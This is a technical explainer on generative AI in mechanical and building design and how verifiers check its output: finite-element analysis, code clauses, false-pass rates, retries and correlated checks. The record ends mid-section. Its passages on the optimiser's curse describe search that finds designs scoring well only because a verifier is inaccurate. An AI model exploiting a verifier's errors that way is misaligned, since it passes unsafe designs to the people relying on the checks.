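# Generative AI in engineering design and the physical and regulatory checks on its output

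## Design generators, finite-element analysis and building codes: the basics

Generative AI in engineering design uses machine-learning models to propose mechanical parts, structures and buildings. An engineer supplies a description, a sketch or a list of requirements, and the model returns a candidate design. Many of these models work like image and text generators. They learn from a large collection of existing designs and produce new ones that resemble them. Their training does not directly test whether a bracket can hold its load or whether people can get out through a corridor.

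A verifier accepts or rejects a proposed design against stated requirements. It can be a simulation, a measuring routine, a rule from a building code or a human reviewer. A hard verifier applies a fixed calculation or rule that the generator cannot alter, but its result can still be wrong. A false pass occurs when a verifier accepts a design that does not meet the real requirement. A feasible design meets every stated physical, geometric and regulatory requirement.

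### What a generator produces

The form of the output determines which checks are possible. An image of a part has no dependable dimensions. Son, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* that image models can draw things that look like blueprints but lack the dimensional precision of real ones. A surface mesh, which describes a shape as a shell of small triangles, has measurable dimensions, but a bolt hole in it is only a ring of triangles, with no record that the hole should be 8 mm wide.

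A CAD program is code that builds a three-dimensional part when it runs in computer-aided design software. The diameter of a hole, for example, is a number in the code, which a checker can read and a later revision can change. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), a paper on text-to-CAD systems, links the popularity of one such language, CadQuery, to its Python syntax, since language models already write Python well. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) adds that a model writing code doesn't have to imitate mouse clicks in a graphical program. A CadQuery program can export its part as a STEP file, the standard format for exchanging CAD models, so that other software can measure and analyse it. Checking that a program runs and produces a closed solid is only a weak test, because, as Son and colleagues remark, such a solid may be 3D-printable and still fail an engineering audit.

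For buildings, the richest output is a building information model (BIM), a digital model whose objects carry types, dimensions and other properties that software can read. Its common open file format is IFC (Industry Foundation Classes). *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 small reading and editing tasks on IFC files, shows how much a simple object involves. When the task is to put a door of 2 by 1 metres in a wall, the test script checks that the door exists and has the right position and size. It also checks that the door fills a matching opening in the wall, because a missing opening may not show in a drawing.

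Of the six language models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing an average of 50.2% of the checks in a task. All six had the most trouble with the integrity checks, which cover relations such as the one between a door, its opening and the wall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.1% on creating objects but only 18.9% on deleting them. Many deletions failed because they left behind something that belonged to the object, such as a door's opening. Newer models may well do better, but the test files were smaller and tidier than real building models.

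### Learning from examples and computing from physics

Engineers used topology optimisation to compute shapes long before generative AI. Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025), in *Optimize Any Topology*, define it as finding the distribution of a limited amount of material, within a given space, that performs best physically. The goal is usually minimum compliance, or maximum stiffness. The engineer sets the space, the supports, the loads and the largest permitted volume of material. The software divides the space into small elements and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then calculates how the structure deforms, works out which elements should gain or lose material, adjusts them and repeats the process. The standard version, SIMP (Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization), penalises in-between densities so that most elements end up either solid or empty.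 A full run takes 200 to 500 rounds, and the engineer has to start over if a load moves.

A diffusion model, the type of generator that Heyrani Nobari and colleagues trained, gets to a shape by another route. During training, a program adds random noise to finished designs, and a neural network learns to predict what was added. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

(actual noise − predicted noise)²

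To generate a design, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps. It takes the loads and supports as inputs, but its training formula has no term for stiffness or stress. The only source of physics is the training examples, which are 2.2 million structures that a SIMP solver had optimised.

On a grid of 256 by 256 elements, their model took about half a second, while SIMP took 69 seconds. A diffusion model can also return several different answers to one problem, whereas a deterministic solver returns a single optimum (*TopoStyle*, 2026).

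Heyrani Nobari and colleagues' hardest test used problems with random shapes, loads and supports. They counted a design as failed if its compliance was more than double that of the SIMP solution, and 39% of the model's designs failed. One failed design they show looks very similar to the optimum but has material slightly out of place at the supports. Ten rounds of ordinary optimisation on each output reduced the failure rate to 16%, so many of the failed designs needed only a small correction. The approach is known to be weak on problems unlike the training data. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) describes learned models as giving convincing results on familiar problems but often struggling with new supports or load directions.

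### Finite-element analysis step by step

de Campos, Drygala and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability*, write the design task as a chain. The geometry, material and loads determine physical fields, such as the stress at every point of a part, and the fields determine performance figures, such as the highest stress. Analysis follows the chain forwards. Design has to go backwards, from the wanted figures to a geometry, and because a design usually has more parameters than there are figures to hit, many different designs can fit.

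Finite-element analysis (FEA) is the usual way to go forwards. It divides a body into small elements and solves for its stresses, displacements, vibration or buckling. The steps are these:

1. The analyst takes the geometry, for example from a STEP file, and often removes details that do not affect strength.
2. Software divides the geometry into a mesh of elements joined at shared points, called nodes. Smaller elements capture sharp changes in stress better but take longer to compute.
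3. The analyst assigns a material, above all its stiffness, and its density where weight or vibration matters.
4. The analyst holds some nodes in place as supports and applies forces to others. One specified combination of forces and supports is a load case, and most designs have several.
5. The solver combines the stiffness of all the elements into one large system of equations, K·u = f, where f lists the known forces, K holds the stiffnesses and u lists the unknown displacements. From the displacements it calculates how far each element stretches or shears, and from that the stress.
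6. The analyst, or a script, compares the results with the limits.

Son and colleagues automated this sequence with two free programs, gmsh for the mesh and CalculiX for the solution. One of their design briefs is for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. Its main tubes must measure exactly 25.4 mm across, which a script can check from the geometry alone. The stress in the tubes may not exceed 246.7 MPa in any of four load cases. In two of those cases, the frame may move at most 25 mm at the driver's helmet. In the rollover case, the buckling load factor must be at least 1.5, so the loads could grow by half before the frame buckled.

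That last figure, a safety factor, is the load or stress a part can bear divided by the load or stress it is expected to bear. All these figures depend on steps 1 to 4, so a misplaced support or a missing load can make a bad design pass.

FEA can be slow, so engineers often train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulation. De Campos and colleagues use surrogates to show the physics of a design in real time, but for high-stakes work they want a conventional simulation of the final design as well.

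### A beam worked by hand

Simple shapes need no mesh. One example is a steel beam that spans 6 m, rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of 15 kN per metre, roughly the weight of a car on each metre. The steel has a stiffness E of 210 GPa. The beam may not sag more than span/250, or 24 mm, and the stress may not exceed 235 MPa. Infosteel's guide *Steel Buildings in Europe* gives this value as the yield strength, the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently, for the common steel grade S235 in thicknesses under 40 mm.

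The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest at mid-span:

M = wL²/8 = 15 × 6²/8 = 67.5 kNm

The highest stress is M/W, where W is the section modulus, a property of the cross-section that standard steel tables list. The sag at mid-span is 5wL⁴/(384EI), where I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the cross-section resists bending. For two standard I-shaped sections the results are:

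| Section | Depth × width | W | I | Stress (limit 235 MPa) | Sag (limit 24 mm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPE 300 | 300 × 150 mm | 557 cm³ | 8,356 cm⁴ | 121 MPa | 14 mm | passes |
| IPE 240 | 240 × 120 mm | 324 cm³ | 3,892 cm⁴ | 208 MPa | 31 mm | fails on sag |

The IPE 240 and IPE 300 sections are both exactly twice as deep as they are wide, so they are hard to tell apart in a picture without a scale. The IPE 240 is a fifth shallower but has less than half the bending stiffness. It would pass a check on stress alone, with a safety factor of 1.13 against yielding, compared with 1.94 for the IPE 300.

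The example leaves out the beam's own weight, which adds about 0.4 kN per metre for the IPE 300, and assumes that the floor above keeps the beam from buckling sideways. A larger omission is load factors, the multipliers that engineers apply to loads when they check strength. Infosteel's beam example multiplies permanent loads by 1.35 and imposed loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.50, but uses neither factor when calculating sag. Applying even the smaller factor to the whole load would raise the stress in the IPE 240 to 281 MPa, and the beam would fail on strength as well.

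The sag limit is partly a matter of choice. According to Infosteel, the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, recommend agreeing such limits with the client for each project, though countries may specify their own. Infosteel lists French limits for roofs that start at span/200 and says Germany has no national limits. At span/200 the permitted sag would be 30 mm, which the IPE 240 would exceed by 1 mm.

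### Prescriptive and performance clauses

A building must also comply with a building code, which consists of numbered requirements called clauses. A prescriptive clause sets a measurable requirement. The Australian Building Codes Board's *NCC 2022 Volume One* (2022), the national code for larger buildings, requires each exit to be at least 1 m wide and doorways on an escape route to be generally at least 750 mm wide. Where staff move patients in beds, the minimum doorway width is 1,200 mm if the corridor is narrower than 2.2 m, and 1,070 mm otherwise.

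Even a simple numerical requirement, such as a minimum door width, needs a rule for measuring it. The Australian Building Codes Board counts only the width that is clear of the handle, the door leaf and the frame. For disabled access, the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards* gives a minimum of 32 inches, measured between the door stop and the face of the door with the door open 90 degrees. A 32-inch door leaf leaves a narrower opening than that, so software that reads only the leaf width from a building model could wrongly pass it.

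A performance clause states the required result but not how to achieve it. The same Australian code requires exits that "allow occupants to evacuate safely", with a number, location and size appropriate to the travel distance, the occupants, the use of the building and its height. Measurement alone can't show whether a design meets that requirement. A designer can comply by following the prescriptive clauses, which the Australian Building Codes Board treats as satisfying the performance clause, or can propose something different and demonstrate that it is safe enough. The two kinds of clause are related because the board derived the prescribed exit widths from an estimate of what a given number of people need to get out safely.

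Performance clauses can be numerical too. Ho (2026), in *National Construction Code 2025 Volume 1*, a training talk for building practitioners in Victoria, describes a change in the new edition of the Australian code. Under the 2022 edition, engineers could argue for the reliability of an unconventional structure in qualitative terms. The new clause sets minimum reliability indices, which depend on the importance of the building and the type of load. A higher index means a lower chance of failure in any given year. By the usual definition, an index of 3 corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 740, and an index of 4 to about 1 in 32,000. Engineers may keep using the old approach for 12 months after the new edition takes effect, which it did in Victoria on 1 May 2026. Software can check a numerical target more easily than a word like "safely", but the check requires a probability calculation,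 whereas checking a door width requires one measurement.

### The basic closed loop

In a closed loop, the verifier's findings go back to the generator, which revises the design and submits it again:

1. Propose: the generator writes a design from the brief, for instance as a CAD program.
2. Build: software runs the program and produces the part or building model. If the program crashes, the error message becomes the report and the loop goes to step 5.
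3. Check: the verifiers measure the geometry, run the load cases and test the code clauses.
4. Report: the software lists each violated requirement, ideally with the measured value, the limit and the location.
5. Revise: the generator changes the design, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. Stop: when every check passes or the attempts run out, the design and its record go to a person.

Son and colleagues built a loop of this kind, limited to ten attempts. A language model writes and revises the CadQuery program, while a separate controller runs the FEA and returns a short report. The model never sees the files that define the analysis, which makes the FEA a hard verifier. Some requests have no solution. De Campos and colleagues give the example of a wing section with negative drag, and argue that a design system should reliably reject such requests.

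If the generator first proposes the IPE 240 for the beam, a report that reads only "fail" doesn't show how much to change. A report that gives the sag as 31 mm against a limit of 24 mm does show this, because sag is inversely proportional to I. The new section needs at least 3,892 × 31/24, or about 5,030 cm⁴. The next standard size up, the IPE 270, has 5,790 cm⁴. Its stress is 157 MPa and its sag 21 mm, so it passes both checks, and at 36 kg per metre it is lighter than the IPE 300 at 42 kg. The loop therefore stops and outputs the IPE 270. If the engineer then applies the missing load factor of 1.50 to the whole load, the same formula gives a stress of 236 MPa, 1 MPa over the limit.

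## Theory: why plausible designs break constraints and what filtering them achieves

The loop that found the IPE 270 had a formula relating sag to the cross-section. A plausibility-trained generator, which learns only to imitate examples, has no such formula and must infer the limits of validity from valid designs alone. Regenwetter and Ahmed, in *From Positive to Negative*, compare this to learning to distinguish two classes from examples of only one.

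### A forbidden band between valid designs

A steel strip 300 mm long might be clamped at one end on a machine whose motor turns 50 times per second. If the strip's natural frequency, the rate at which it swings when struck, is close to 50 Hz, the motor will make it vibrate violently. The specification might therefore forbid natural frequencies between 45 and 55 Hz. The standard formula for a clamped strip gives a frequency of about 9.3 Hz per millimetre of thickness at this length, regardless of width.

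On a chart of width against thickness, the forbidden designs form a straight band covering thicknesses from 4.85 to 5.92 mm, with valid designs on both sides. Strips 4.5 mm (42 Hz) and 6.5 mm (60 Hz) thick are both valid, but a strip of their average thickness, 5.5 mm, has a frequency of 51 Hz and is invalid. A 5.9 mm strip is also invalid, although it looks the same as a valid 6.0 mm strip.

Suppose the training examples spread evenly over thicknesses from 2 to 10 mm, except for the band. The generator reproduces this spread with a slight blur, a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The valid range is 6.92 mm wide in total and the band has two edges, so the share of strips that land in the band is about

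2 × 0.4 × 0.2 / 6.92 = 2.3%

where 0.4 comes from the shape of the normal curve. Halving the blur halves the share, but any blur at all leaves some invalid strips.

*Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023) describes a test of this kind, in which a ring-shaped forbidden band separates two valid regions. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress designs into a few numbers and rebuild them, met the constraint with 85.7% of its outputs. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated designs from real ones, reached 91.7%.

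Diffusion models also generate samples in the gaps between clusters of training data. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) traced the cause in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3 and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between the clusters, where the training set had no points. A diffusion model moves each noisy sample towards more probable values. Halfway between two clusters, the correct direction switches abruptly from one cluster to the other, but the neural network learns a gradual switch, so some samples end up in between. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the model filled only the gaps between nearest neighbouring clusters.

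The stray samples changed more than the others in the last denoising steps. Aithal and colleagues used that difference to filter out over 95% of the stray samples in artificial datasets while keeping 96% of the good ones. The filter works for outputs unlike anything in the training data, but it is less promising for a strip 0.05 mm inside the band, which closely resembles many valid ones.

In the experiments by Aithal and colleagues, more training data and wider gaps both reduced the problem. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, tested a harder arrangement, with a forbidden region in the middle of each cluster. For a GAN of fixed size, the share of invalid points rose from 10.7% with 1,000 valid training examples to 11.6% with 4,000 and 11.9% with 16,000. In a second test, with many small circular holes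 in an even spread of points, the invalid share fell from 6.0% to 3.2% and then levelled off at 3.3%. Adding invalid examples to the training data, the subject of the next section, lowered these rates much more.

### What the training loss leaves out

Many generators learn by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

loss = −average of ln q(x) over the training designs

where q(x) is the probability the generator gives to design x. Invalid designs never enter the average. They matter only indirectly, because probability spent on them is not available for valid ones. If a generator gives invalid designs a total share v, then moving that share to the valid designs in proportion improves the loss by −ln(1 − v). For the 2.3% of strips in the forbidden band, the improvement is 0.023.

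*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a good image model altered to output pure noise 99% of the time. The model's loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61, while the losses of different models on images of only 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands. Similarly, a poor model could output realistic images 99% of the time with almost no increase in its loss. The loss is therefore a very weak indicator of output quality.

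By contrast, a loss averaged over the generator's own designs is infinite if the generator gives any invalid design a nonzero probability. Regenwetter and colleagues write the training goal in this form. Computing this loss requires the true probability of each generated design, which is unknown, so practical methods use approximations or a somewhat different objective.

A generator that can't represent the valid region does even worse. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a generator that can only draw points evenly from a rectangle, while the valid points fill an irregular shape. Maximum likelihood selects the smallest rectangle around all the data, and most of that rectangle may be invalid. The paper's remedy is an oracle that labels any proposed point as valid or invalid. The number of queries the learner needs can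 grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if it must still output a box, but only polynomially if it may output another kind of distribution. An error-free verifier could act as such an oracle, which is a theoretical case for using one during training as well as afterwards.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on errors that holds even when the training data contain none. They mix valid outputs with an equal number of random errors and classify each as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The result is

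error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of possible valid and invalid outputs and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model that only repeats its training examples makes no errors, but it hasn't learned the distribution. The bound is probably weak for engineering, because most random errors are obvious nonsense. A model could sort those almost perfectly and still propose 5.9 mm strips.

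A model that perfectly matched a distribution of valid designs would generate no invalid ones. When a model trained to match such a distribution still violates constraints, *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) attributes the violations to limited model capacity and a limited number of samples.

### How much of the design space is valid

Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints*, derive a bound from the size of the valid region. Let μ be the share of the whole design space that is valid, and K the highest factor by which the generator favours any valid design over an even spread. Then

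valid share of outputs ≤ K × μ

If one random design in a million is valid, a generator needs a K of at least 900,000 to produce a valid design 90% of the time. Exact requirements are the extreme case. The off-road frame in the previous section needs tubes exactly 25.4 mm in diameter. Unless the specification allows a tolerance, a generator that draws the diameter from a continuous range will almost never meet this requirement, because only one of infinitely many possible values is valid. A CAD program can meet it by including the number 25.4 directly.

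Zhao and colleagues use a similar method for tangrams, puzzles in which seven pieces must touch without overlapping. Their generator places one piece at a time against the edge of another, which guarantees contact. They regard the failure of continuous generators on such problems as a structural limitation. Their bound alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't specify K, and image generators routinely concentrate their output on a tiny fraction of all possible images.

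Failure rates vary widely. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark, EngiBench, in which nearly 100% of a diffusion method's designs violated constraints on a beam problem and a heat conduction problem. Regenwetter and colleagues trained a generator on 30,000 valid ship hulls, and 94% of the hulls it produced were invalid. On their 11 other engineering problems, such as gearboxes, trusses and pressure vessels, between 0.3% and 5.4% of an ordinary GAN's designs were invalid.

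### The share of accepted designs that are valid

A verifier can remove many of the invalid designs. What remains depends on p, the share of proposals that are valid, r, the chance that a valid one passes, and a, the chance that an invalid one passes. Out of all proposals, a share pr is valid and passes, and a share (1 − p)a is invalid and passes. The valid share of accepted designs is therefore

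pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

With r = 0.95 and a = 0.02, 10,000 proposals give these results:

| Valid proposals (p) | Valid designs that pass | Invalid designs that pass | Valid share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| 6% | 570 | 188 | 75% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but a poor generator produces many more invalid designs, and 2% of them pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, derives the same formula for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. To reach 92% at p = 1%, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.08%. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would require the verifier to reject all of about 3,700 known invalid designs.

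A better generator raises p, the share of designs that are valid, but it can also raise a, the share of invalid designs that pass the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the verifier and a much larger set as the truth. The share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but across all 17 this share correlated almost perfectly with skill (0.97). Presumably better models make subtler mistakes. If a design generator improved from p = 0.2 to p = 0.6 while a rose from 0.02 to 0.31, the valid share of accepted designs would fall from 92% to 82%.

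Iyengar found that resetting the pass mark for each generator removed this effect for verifiers that give a score. A plain pass/fail test has no pass mark to reset. Engineers can tighten an FEA stress limit by demanding a larger safety factor, but this only helps if the false passes are close to the limit.

### Retries

If the verifier rejects a design, the system can ask for another. Let s = pr + (1 − p)a be the chance that a single proposal passes. With up to N independent attempts, the chance of ending with a valid accepted design is, as Iyengar derives,

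(pr/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that anything passes, approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the valid share from the table above and does not contain N. For r = 0.95 and a = 0.02 the outcomes are:

| Valid proposals (p) | Attempts allowed | Ends with a valid design | Ends with an invalid design | Ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 19% | 2% | 79% |
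| 20% | 10 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| 20% | 100 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% | 17% | 74% |
| 1% | 100 | 31% | 64% | 5% |

At p = 1%, allowing 100 attempts instead of one almost guarantees an accepted design, but about two thirds of those designs are invalid. With more attempts, the valid share of accepted designs stays constant for a single task but falls across a mixture of tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that easy tasks need only a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard ones, where false passes are more likely. If a false pass has harmful consequences, as when code with a subtle bug goes into use, further attempts soon bring less benefit and eventually make the outcome worse.

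The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In a closed loop, the generator receives the verifier's findings, which can raise p, as the reported sag did for the beam. The findings can also steer the generator towards designs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Searching for the best score

Many systems generate a batch of designs and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 100 candidate parts all have a true peak stress of 250 MPa, over the 235 MPa limit, and the analysis of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 MPa. Each part has a 6.7% chance of passing. But the lowest of the 100 results will be about 225 MPa on average, and it has a 99.9% chance of passing.

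Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too favourable, and the error tends to grow with the number of options. Averaging the errors over all designs doesn't reveal this bias, because in this example they average zero. A related idea, Goodhart's law, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A generator that can't alter the calculation can still produce designs that score well because the calculation is inaccurate for them, as in the solar-panel designs among the case reports below.

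Zhao and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a tangram silhouette matched a description. On ordinary test examples, it was almost as accurate as people. But when a search algorithm optimized for the network's score, it found silhouettes that scored well without matching the description. The researchers had to keep retraining the network on such silhouettes.

Choosing the design with the top score can be better than choosing any design that passes. Iyengar shows that, with enough candidates, the result of choosing the top score depends on how reliable the verifier is among its highest scores, whereas the result of choosing randomly among accepted candidates depends on its average reliability. On a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% for an answer that AI judges had accepted. On hard science questions,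 the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46 to 49% from a single judge. The two methods therefore have to be compared for each verifier.

### Running cheap checks first

Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, a survey of AI in software and chip design, describe a common imbalance: generators are fast and the tools that evaluate their output are slow. Running the checks in sequence, and stopping at the first failure, reduces the cost. Suppose 1,000 designs go through three checks with these hypothetical figures:

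| Check | Time per design | Share it rejects | Designs it receives | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program builds a closed solid | 2 seconds | 50% | 1,000 | 0.6 hours |
| Dimensions and clearances | 10 seconds | 40% | 500 | 1.4 hours |
| FEA | 10 minutes | 60% | 300 | 50 hours |

The sequence takes 52 hours, compared with 170 hours for running every check on every design. Swapping the last two checks would raise the total to 84 hours. The same 120 designs pass in all three cases, provided that each check's result doesn't depend on its place in the order.

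If the checks reject designs independently of one another, the expected total time is shortest when they run in increasing order of time divided by the share of designs rejected. The dimension check takes 10/0.4 = 25 seconds per rejection and FEA takes 600/0.6 = 1,000 seconds, so the dimension check goes first. A slower check can still go earlier if it rejects a much larger share.

A fast approximation of a slow check is riskier, because its mistakes change which designs survive. If a surrogate model screens designs before FEA and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones, those designs never reach FEA, and r falls from 0.95 to 0.855. Iyengar found a case in which such losses outweighed the gains. AI agents with one attempt at each software fault fixed 32.5% of the faults when the system submitted their attempts unchecked. They fixed only 25.1% when an AI verifier could block an attempt, because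 the verifier blocked some correct fixes and the agents could not try again.

An approximation may also omit something altogether. Chip designers often judge a layout by its estimated total wire length. Tschand and colleagues describe this estimate as fast and useful, though it omits congestion, signal timing and power supply quality.

### When two checks share their errors

Two checks ought to be safer than one. If each passes 2% of invalid designs and their errors are independent, both pass 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. At p = 1%, the first check raises the valid share from 1% to 32% and the second raises it to 96%. But the multiplication is only correct for independent errors. In general,

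chance that both pass an invalid design = a₁ × (chance that the second passes it, given that the first did)

If the second check passes half of the invalid designs that got past the first, the valid share after both is only 48%.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 already used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work among themselves, and every program had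 to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

The researchers then ran one million random tests on each program and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. If the errors had been independent, two or more programs would have failed the same test about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together.

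According to the counts in their tables, an average program failed in about 700 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together in about 13. If the failures had been independent, a pair would have been expected to fail together in only 0.4. Adding a second program therefore made an undetected failure about 50 times rarer, but multiplying the failure rates would have exaggerated the benefit more than thirtyfold.

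About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

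The experiment covered only one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming fails. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

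AI judges share errors too. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 51% to 53%, but it cut that share by a quarter on the hard science questions.

Whether a second check on a mechanical part helps depends on where the errors come from. Using two FEA programs with different solvers protects against a bug in one of them. But if both read the same load file and it omits a load case, they will give the same wrong answer. A second engineer who works out the loads from the brief is more likely to notice the omission, though the brief itself may be wrong.

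### What a pass establishes

The false-pass rate depends on whether a valid design is defined as one that meets the checked requirements, meets the complete specification or is safe in use. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 proposals meet every checked requirement and that the checks make no mistakes. Measured against the checked requirements, the false-pass rate is zero. If only 1,800 of the 2,000 also meet the complete specification, then 200 of the 8,200 designs that violate it have passed. Measured against the complete specification, the false-pass rate is 2.4%, and one in ten accepted designs is invalid.

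The IPE 270 met the requirements that were checked but not the complete specification. A strength check with factored loads would have caught this. Even a design that meets a complete specification can be unsafe, for instance if people use it in a way that the specification's writers didn't foresee.

More testing helps only up to a point. The least reliable program in the 1986 experiment failed almost 1% of the million tests. If its 200 acceptance cases were similar to those tests, it had about a 14% chance of passing them all. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software, whose permitted failure rates are far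 lower. It adds that experiments can't establish at that level that separately written versions fail independently, so combining versions doesn't avoid the problem.

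## Training experiments: teaching generators physics and constraints

Training a generator only on valid designs gives it no direct information about which designs are invalid. Researchers have tried to add information in four ways. They train the generator on invalid designs as well, guide generation with a surrogate model, add a physical equation to the training loss, or reward the generator for designs that pass a simulation.

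### Learning from invalid designs

Regenwetter and colleagues call invalid training examples negative data. These examples often take little extra work to collect, because people who build a dataset by searching for valid designs already find and discard many invalid ones.

Their method, which dates from 2023 and 2024, changes the discriminator, the second network in a GAN. Around any point in the design space, an ordinary discriminator estimates

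valid / (valid + generated)

where the terms are the densities of valid training examples and of generated designs. The generator moves its output towards points with a high score. The new discriminator learns three classes instead of two, so the score becomes

valid / (valid + generated + invalid)

In the vibrating-strip example, a network of limited precision can't separate valid from invalid thicknesses near the edge of the forbidden band. If a small neighbourhood there contains 40 valid and 40 generated examples, the ordinary score is 0.5, the same as everywhere else once the two distributions match, so training doesn't push the generator to change its output. Adding 120 invalid examples to the same neighbourhood lowers the score to 0.2.

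A generator can respond by retreating to a few safe designs, a failure known as mode collapse. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore add a diversity penalty,

−(1/B) × ln det S

where B is the number of designs in a batch and S is a table of the similarities between them. For two designs with a similarity of 0.5 the penalty is 0.14, and for two near-copies with a similarity of 0.99 it is 1.96.

On the artificial problem with a forbidden region in the middle of each cluster, training on 16,000 valid examples left 11.9% of the output invalid. Training on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples reduced that share to 2.0%. Results were more mixed on 12 engineering problems, five of which are in the table with their shares of invalid designs. "Two classes" is an older method that puts invalid and generated designs into a single class.

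| Problem | Ordinary GAN | Two classes | Three classes and diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Welded beam | 1.74% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Car impact | 4.78% | 1.92% | 3.84% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77% | 2.85% | 5.46% |
| Ship hull | 93.97% | 93.54% | 92.05% |

The new method had a higher average failure rate than the ordinary GAN on three of the 12 problems, though none of those differences was statistically significant. On their project page, *Negative Data Generative Models*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues claim reductions in violations of 23 to 97% across more than a dozen problems. The published results for the 12 engineering problems don't fit that range, since the method's largest reduction is 79% and its reduction for ship hulls is only 2%.

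A further test used topology optimisation, with the single requirement that all the material be connected. In the published averages over six training runs, an ordinary GAN produced connected structures 67% of the time. The model trained with negative data did so 82% of the time when the negative examples were structures to which a program had added small floating patches, and 85% when they were disconnected structures generated by an ordinary GAN, which resemble valid ones more closely. The project page gives slightly different figures of 64% for the ordinary model and 84% for the model with negative data. With the artificial patches, the average share of disconnected pixels rose from 0.20% to 0.28%, so failures were rarer but larger. With the GAN-generated examples, it fell to 0.11%.

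Training on negative data makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. The generator learns a limit only from labelled examples on either side of it, so if the motor in the strip example ran at a different speed, someone would have to relabel the data and retrain the generator. Regenwetter and colleagues also found that discarding bad designs after generation, using a classifier trained on the same invalid examples, gave higher validity than any of their generators. For ship hulls, they estimated that filtering an ordinary generator's output this way would take 33 times as long per hull.

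### Steering the denoising steps

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (Mazé and Ahmed, 2022) introduced TopoDiff, a diffusion model that generates stiff structures on a grid. Most earlier networks for this task learned to match a SIMP solution pixel by pixel. Mazé and Ahmed objected that a structure can match almost every pixel and still lack material at a critical place, such as the joint between a strut and its support. Disconnected material also barely affects a pixel score.

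TopoDiff adds two surrogate models, which work during generation. One predicts the compliance of a half-finished structure and the other the probability that it has no floating material. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes an average for the next image, and the surrogates shift it:

new mean = mean − λ₁ × variance × (slope of predicted compliance) + λ₂ × variance × (slope of ln probability of no floating material)

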